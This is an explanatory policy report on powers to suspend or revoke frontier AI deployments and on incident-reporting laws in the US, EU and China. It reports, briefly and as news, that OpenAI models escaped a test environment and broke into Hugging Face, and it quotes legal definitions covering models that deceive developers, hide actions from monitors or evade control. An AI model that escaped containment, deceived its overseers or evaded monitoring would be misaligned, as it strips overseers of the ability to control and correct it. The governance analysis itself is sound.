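# Suspending and revoking permission to deploy frontier AI, and the incident reports this depends on

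## What deployment licenses and incident reports are

A deployment license is a public authority's permission to make an AI model available for use. Where the law requires a license, releasing a model without one is illegal, and the authority can attach conditions to the license, suspend it temporarily or revoke it permanently. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that something has gone seriously wrong with a model. Airlines, drug makers, banks and power stations have worked under both licensing and incident reporting for decades. AI developers mostly have not, and governments are now hurrying to decide whether they should.

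### Frontier models and how developers deploy them

The debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term more narrowly in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They applied it to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They deliberately wrote "could" because nobody knows what a new model can do until people have tested it, and often not even then, so a rule that applied only to models of proven danger would apply too late.

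The white paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators want a numerical threshold, and they usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The white paper mentions 10²⁶ operations as a rough marker for models beyond any that existed in 2023, and SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the same figure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out how quickly that figure became outdated. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less compute than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, whatever the size of any one model. No agreed definition has emerged, and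 each law sets its own threshold.

Developers deploy these models in three ways, and an order to stop works differently in each. The most common is a hosted service. The model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior) stay on servers the developer controls, and customers reach the model through a chatbot or a programming interface. The developer can log what customers do, cut off some of them, or shut down the whole service.

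Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies. Weights can also spread after a limited release. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then adapted LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They later took it offline over worries about cost and safety, but the code for rebuilding it stayed on the web.

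Finally, a developer can use a model only inside its own company. The white paper noted in 2023 that firms often do this before a wide release, which blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. A license that covers only public release does not cover a model under test, and this has since become a practical problem. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

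### Licenses and the ways of losing them

The terms for stopping a deployment come from older fields, and a driver's license is enough to tell them apart.

| Measure | For a driver | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| License | The state lets a person drive after a test, perhaps only with glasses | An authority allows a release once the developer has met safety standards |
| Refusal of approval | The examiner fails the candidate | The authority turns the application down and the model never launches |
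| Suspension | The state takes the license for three months, then gives it back | The developer must withdraw or restrict the model until the authority lifts the order |
| Revocation | The state cancels the license and the driver has to apply afresh | The permission ends and the developer has to apply again |
| Recall | The carmaker calls in every car with a faulty brake, whoever drives it | The developer withdraws or repairs copies that are already in use |
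| Court injunction | A neighbor persuades a judge to bar a trucker from a shared lane | A judge orders the developer to stop, at the request of a government or an injured party |

Strictly speaking, an authority can suspend only a permission that it has given. Where no law requires a license for a frontier model, a government that wants the model offline has to use a power that legislators wrote for something else, or go to court. In finance, regulators can revoke a bank's license, but they can also restrict activities that need no license. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies. In AI policy, "suspension" is also used loosely for any temporary order to stop or limit a deployment. A summary suspension takes effect before the developer has had a hearing. "De facto licensing" means that developers in practice wait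 for the government's approval even though no law requires it.

Recall suits AI less than any other measure does. Recalling a hosted model is almost the same as suspending it, since the developer shuts off access either way. Recalling published weights barely works, because nobody keeps a record of who has downloaded them, as registration records do for cars. The only dependable measure for published weights is to refuse permission before they are released.

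Governments can also require licenses for steps before deployment. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a system in which Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. The main reason to start this early is that someone could steal the weights before the developer releases the model. Anderljung and colleagues make the same argument and compare training a frontier model to test-flying experimental aircraft, which requires a special certificate in the United States even though it is research. They also worry that licensing would burden newcomers, and suggest subsidies for smaller firms.

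### Why the power to stop and the duty to report depend on each other

A developer knows far more about its model than any authority does. It holds its own test results, logs of how customers use the model, and internal messages about recent failures. It also employs many of the people who could interpret them. Smith observed that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia and is scarce in the US federal government. The European Union has the same difficulty. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

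Pre-release tests narrow this gap but don't close it. People keep finding new abilities in a model after its launch by training it further on special data, connecting it to other software, or telling it to reason step by step. They also find new faults. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. So if a license is based on pre-release tests, the evidence behind it goes out of date, and the developer is usually the first to see the newer evidence.

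An authority that can stop a model but gets no reports will therefore tend to act late. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, Gao writes. The Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026. In November the Commission, which could by then fine both OpenAI and Anthropic, was asking them how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

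Without details of an incident, an authority also cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model itself, in one customer's setup or in a safeguard that somebody forgot to turn on. It therefore cannot choose a narrow remedy and can only stop everything or do nothing. Anderljung and colleagues write, "All administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information." They would let regulators demand documents, visit sites and order audits, and would have companies report accidents above a certain severity without waiting for a request.

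Reports without a power to act have a different weakness, because the authority can see a developer retreat from its safety promises but cannot stop it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contends that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule held them to those promises. ARI is promoting its own legislative proposal, so its account may be too harsh, but an authority would need the power to act even if only one developer had backed away.

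Reports do some good even if nobody can order a shutdown. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are, and reports serve that purpose. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure while the dangers remain uncertain. It is weaker in an emergency, when a model is already doing harm and a report is useful only if the authority can act on it the same day.

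Tying suspension to incident reports gives a company a reason to report late or leave something out, because the company that must file the report is also the one whose permission to deploy could be suspended. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, for instance on how much compute a developer has used and how its models scored in evaluations.

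### From the 2023 proposal to December 2026

Licensing had many supporters in 2023. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, called for a licensing regime, and a poll that April found that 70 percent of Americans favored a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Frontier AI Regulation* was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It listed licensing as one option alongside voluntary certification and ordinary enforcement with fines. It said licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could be too heavy a burden for the models of the day. It also warned that early rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that established companies could benefit from them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and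 Josh Hawley were less hesitant and proposed a framework that included licenses for advanced models.

Over the next two years, legislators moved away from licensing. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care, and let the state's attorney general sue for damages after a catastrophe. It did not include a license, but the governor vetoed even this. California, New York and Illinois later passed frontier AI laws, but according to ARI, none of them requires developers to make their safety practices adequate to the risks.

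Licensing came back in June 2026 through the executive branch, without a statute. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back another, and ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, three more bills had been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would displace stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which is the full version of the 2023 licensing idea.

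The United States does not yet have a statute that licenses frontier models, and the federal government relies mainly on promises from the leading developers. Six companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

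The European Union does the reverse, requiring no license before release but holding a statutory power to intervene. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the open letter urges it to go as far as market removal where the answers warrant it.

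China comes closest to a working license. Providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people go through a filing procedure with the internet regulator, and apps built on a filed model register with its local offices. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October, with 133 of the services added in September and October. Every app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The trade publication Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) treats this system as a ready-made way to control the release of dangerous models too. However, the stated criterion for filing is a service's influence on the public, not its ability to help with a cyberattack.

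An authority that wants to be able to stop a deployment has much the same tasks under any of these systems. It needs legal power over the model, whether the developer hosts it, publishes it or keeps it in-house. It has to settle which incidents developers must report, to whom and how fast. It then has to get reports that are complete and true, which regulators of robotaxis and other technologies have repeatedly failed to do. It also has to keep the threat of revocation from deterring developers from reporting. It must decide what finding justifies a suspension, and what hearing the developer gets before or after. Someone then has to carry out the order and decide when the developer may deploy the model again.

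## Which legal powers can stop an AI deployment

An authority can stop an activity most easily when the activity requires its permission, because it only has to withdraw that permission. California could do this to a robotaxi company in 2023 because the company needed state permits to carry passengers. No US authority can do this to a frontier model. The other powers that governments have or want vary widely in how fast they work and in whether they cover published weights or models that developers use only in-house.

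### Blocking powers that exist only on paper

In June 2026 two of the leading developers published plans for federal regulation, eight days apart, and disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated before launch by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a launch, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the plan, points out that the strength of the requirement therefore depends on CAISI's staffing. A developer that ignored a bad result would still risk lawsuits over severe harms. But Khan notes that the plan treats liability only as a principle, without details, and damages come after the harm.

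OpenAI's design still has some merit. Khan observes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and CAISI would have to test for both. A veto based on an unreliable test could keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would give the power to stop a deployment to a government agency, but does not specify which one. The agency would oversee companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the agency found a violation, such as a missing risk report, it could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until the developer fixed the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict models already in use.

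Khan describes this as a regime in which the government can block or reverse deployments, much as an aviation regulator can. Anthropic is more tentative. It presents these remedies as options, suggests that policymakers might start with something lighter, and includes a variant in which the agency would have to sue for every remedy. Under both companies' plans, a developer in good standing could launch a model without the government's permission. After a bad finding, the agency in Anthropic's plan could hold up the developer's next model, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not.

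The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Roughly, this means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The power would cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it would apply to a model still being tested. An order could be limited to one group of customers or one kind of use, or apply only while the model lacked a particular safeguard.

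An order would take effect as soon as the government served it on the developer. In an emergency the Secretary could act on a preliminary judgment, but that order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. The bill therefore allows suspension but not revocation. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The only licenses in the bill are for the auditors who would assess the very largest developers.

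Published weights also limit what an order can stop. An order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It probably wouldn't bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them alone.

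One clause of the bill would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might change American practice more than the suspension power itself. A developer could sue over any other restriction of that kind. The government could then no longer use export controls for this purpose, though it might still be able to if it cited espionage or foreign policy as the reason. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

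The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a company to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down altogether after a "covered incident". Such an incident need not harm anybody. It would be enough for a model to hide an action from a monitoring system, or to pursue a goal its developer did not intend, outside structured testing. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, the sponsors present the power as one over systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

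The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This leaves out models that companies keep internal and developers that only publish weights.

Sponsors from both parties introduced each bill on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, lead the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither bill has become law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached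 the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cites a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation as obstacles. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The powers in the EU's AI Act are based on product-safety law, which lets a regulator remove a faulty toaster from sale without having licensed it first. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers. Recalling it means getting it back from the organizations that already use it, or taking it out of service there.

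National authorities hold these powers over AI systems, including "high-risk" ones, such as those that companies use for hiring and credit decisions or build into products like medical devices. If an authority has good reason to think a system is dangerous, it evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other member states must take matching steps. An authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

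Few of the high-risk rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also shifts some supervision to the Commission's AI Office, which becomes the supervisor when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with most well-known chatbots. There are exceptions for fields such as policing.

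The powers over general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay, are already in force and belong to the Commission alone. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. These powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a developer that refuses risks one of the Act's large fines. But a fine is the main way to enforce a request, and a company that expected to earn more by keeping its model available might choose to pay.

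It is not an emergency power either, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act, and the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments instead. A withdrawal covers only the EU market. This works well enough for a hosted model, because the developer can block European customers, but it does little about weights that Europeans have already downloaded. The Act also mostly does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, or to models that a company uses only for its internal processes.

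### Powers made for other purposes

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo the Institute for Law & AI wrote while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, concludes that existing US laws could not support a full licensing system. It ranks export controls among the most promising partial substitutes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline.

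Export controls are fast because the Commerce Department can tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular action needs a license, without first writing a rule for everyone. The department also keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a license to export, either to any country or to certain ones. The regulations define "export" broadly enough to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, so a developer that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign may have to cut off all of them.

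However, the export regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The government can therefore restrict a model kept on its developer's servers but not one that anyone can download, which is rather perverse because the developer can monitor how people use the hosted model. It is also unclear whether letting a foreign customer send questions to a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the weights never leave the server. Purely internal use by American staff is not an export.

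The memo ranks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, even higher on its list. In theory, the president could use it to make unlicensed companies put other work ahead of building dangerous models. Biden's administration used the Act to demand safety test results from developers, but presidents have normally used it to increase production of goods such as masks and ventilators in the pandemic. No president has used its power to allocate materials and services since the Cold War. When the memo appeared, the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

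The General Data Protection Regulation gives the data-protection authority in every EU country the power to limit or ban the processing of personal data, which can stop an AI deployment. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power in March 2023, years before the AI Act applied to chatbots. It ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after improving its privacy notices and adding an age check.

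The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which showed the limits of using data protection law to stop a deployment. DeepSeek had argued that EU law did not apply to it. Its weights also stayed available to download, and someone who runs them on a private computer sends DeepSeek no data for the Garante to protect. Data protection law is poorly suited to catastrophic risks too, because an authority has to object to how a company handles personal data, and a company may handle it lawfully even if its model helps people make weapons.

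Consumer-protection law is broader and slower. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can bring similar suits. In December 2023 the commission obtained a five-year ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came more than three years after that deployment ended. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner if the government shows that it will probably win.

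### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

As written, the Trump administration's main policy on frontier models does not stop any deployment. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and can choose those partners together with the government.

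The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* shows that press reports misread it as a review before public release. The order does not define "trusted partners" and sets no date by which everyone else gets the model, so a willing developer and a willing government could limit a model to a small group indefinitely.

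The administration describes all of this as cooperation. Trump wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." He also promises in it to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation." The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defenses. On this view, early access simply gives the government and operators of critical infrastructure time to fix their systems before criminals get a powerful hacking tool.

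Events that month make the account harder to accept. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI attributed the limits to a government request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements and argues that if the government punishes companies that do not go along with a program, the program is voluntary in name only.

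The center is a left-leaning think tank and dislikes this administration, but the charge also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime and says nobody, including the administration, knows what it requires. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. GPT-5.6 was already on general release by then, so the government had held it back without a finished framework to follow.

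The Center for American Progress is as worried about the secrecy as about the power. In its hypothetical examples, a government names only one political party as a trusted partner before an election, or delays a model to help a rival company in which the president's family has invested. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

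"De facto licensing" is a fair description of at least the GPT-5.6 case. OpenAI had a finished model it wanted to release, and it waited for an approval that no law required. But one delayed launch and one forced withdrawal are little evidence of a settled system. The arrangement also lacks two things that make a license tolerable to the company that needs one: published criteria and a formal decision that the company can challenge. For the government, the weakness is that the arrangement depends on developers' cooperation. Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make the process compulsory without a statute. If a developer refused a request, the government would have to use export controls or some other existing law and defend that choice before a judge.

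### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing. Regulators can warn a provider or order it to correct a violation. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. The Cyberspace Administration can also arrange technical blocking of services from abroad that break the rules.

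This works quickly against a chatbot that the Chinese public uses. However, the measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could run a dangerous model in-house without filing anything. Suspending a company's public service would also not recover weights it had already published.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can order | Speed | Which deployments it reaches | Main weakness |
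|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | An unnamed US agency, perhaps only through the courts | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on deployed ones | Depends on the version Congress chooses | Mainly models already deployed | Tentative, and no law yet |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | An evaluation before release | Has a deadline, after which the developer may launch | Models awaiting release | CAISI cannot block a launch |
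| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction for 45 or 90 days, renewable after a final order | Immediate once served | Hosted and internal models, and those in development | Very high threshold; misses independent copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from cutting off users to full shutdown | After an incident | Hosted services of large companies | Misses in-house models and developers that only publish weights |
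| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Correction, ban, withdrawal, recall | Operator has up to 15 working days | Systems on the EU market | Most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal, recall | No fixed deadline | Models on the EU market | Relies on fines; mostly misses internal use |
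| US export controls | Commerce Department | A license requirement for exports, including access by foreigners | Can be immediate | Hosted models, though developers could contest this | Exempts published software |
| Data-protection order | Authorities in each EU country | A limit or ban on processing personal data | Can be immediate | Hosted services with users in that country | Needs a privacy violation |
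| Consumer-protection suit | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Through a court or settlement, a ban or changes to the product | Often years, unless a judge grants an early injunction | Mostly products that consumers use | Usually comes after the harm |
| China's filing system | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Correction, suspension, blocking of foreign services | Correction usually comes first | Services for the mainland public | Exempts in-house use |
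| Executive Order 14409 | White House and security agencies | Nothing; it can only ask | Held back GPT-5.6 for 12 days | Models from developers that cooperate | No statute and no published criteria |

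## Which incidents developers must report, to whom and how fast

An authority can use these powers in time only if it learns of problems quickly. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed laws requiring developers to report incidents. The deadlines range from one to fifteen days, but how the law defines a reportable incident matters more. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a California official concluded that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

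### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, since Illinois largely copied the other two states, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Four kinds of event count:

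- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

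A "catastrophic risk" involves harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

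Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the clause on stolen weights until someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also covers thefts that damage property.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The statute does not specify whether discovery happens when engineers notice something unusual or when lawyers decide that it qualifies as an incident. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by setting the deadline at 72 hours after the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York also allows 72 hours, counted either from that point or from the developer's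 determination that an incident has occurred, which could cause disputes if the two dates differ. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. These authorities will learn little from the required contents, which are the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and, on the official form, whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that finds out more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

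The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets only an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also file reports, and in California they use the same confidential portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page about the law from the state's emergency office, Cal OES.

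A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California if it fails to report an incident. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any developer this large, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

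### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on reporting).

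The Act's definition is much broader than the American one in most respects. One serious illness is enough, nobody needs to have lost control of the model, and a hiring system that illegally discriminates can qualify. But the Act has no equivalent of the states' clause on deception, which can apply before any harm has occurred.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement," roughly a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. A provider that needs more time can file an incomplete report first. It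 must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could spoil an investigation of the cause.

Article 73 also requires the regulator to take appropriate measures within seven days of the notice, while the state laws only require their agencies to review the reports they receive. The Article 73 duty has had little practical effect so far because most of the high-risk rules have been postponed.

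Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," a category that covers the most capable models. They must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay," but the article doesn't set a specific number of days.

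Under the EU's Code of Practice, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

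The Code also asks for far more information than the states do. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response so far, and its recommendations to the authorities. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version includes a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. Developers must keep their records for at least five years. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a practical reason for keeping records from the start: the early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer notices anything wrong.

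| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the incident | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement |
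| First report due | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
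| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal | Same as California | Same as California | May start incomplete; an investigation must follow | Under the Code, seven items at first, then root cause and related patterns |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
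| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by national law | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### How nuclear plants and automated cars report

Older industries report much smaller events, and report some of those events much sooner. Sections 50.72 and 50.73 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, as they stood in 2025, sort events at power reactors by urgency. An operator that declares an emergency has one hour to notify the commission. It has four hours if safety equipment unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor, and eight hours for various other problems, including a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. These deadlines apply even if nobody was hurt. For many of these events, the operator then has 60 days from discovery to file a written report on the causes, the consequences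 for safety, the repairs and any similar past events. The commission publishes the notices.

Carmakers and robotaxi companies report crashes under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021. Under the June 2025 version, a company has five days to report a crash in which, for example, someone died or went to the hospital, if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies report lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The deadline runs from when the company receives "notice," which can be a news story or a customer's complaint that the company has not verified. This leaves much less room for dispute than California's rule, which counts from "discovering" the incident.

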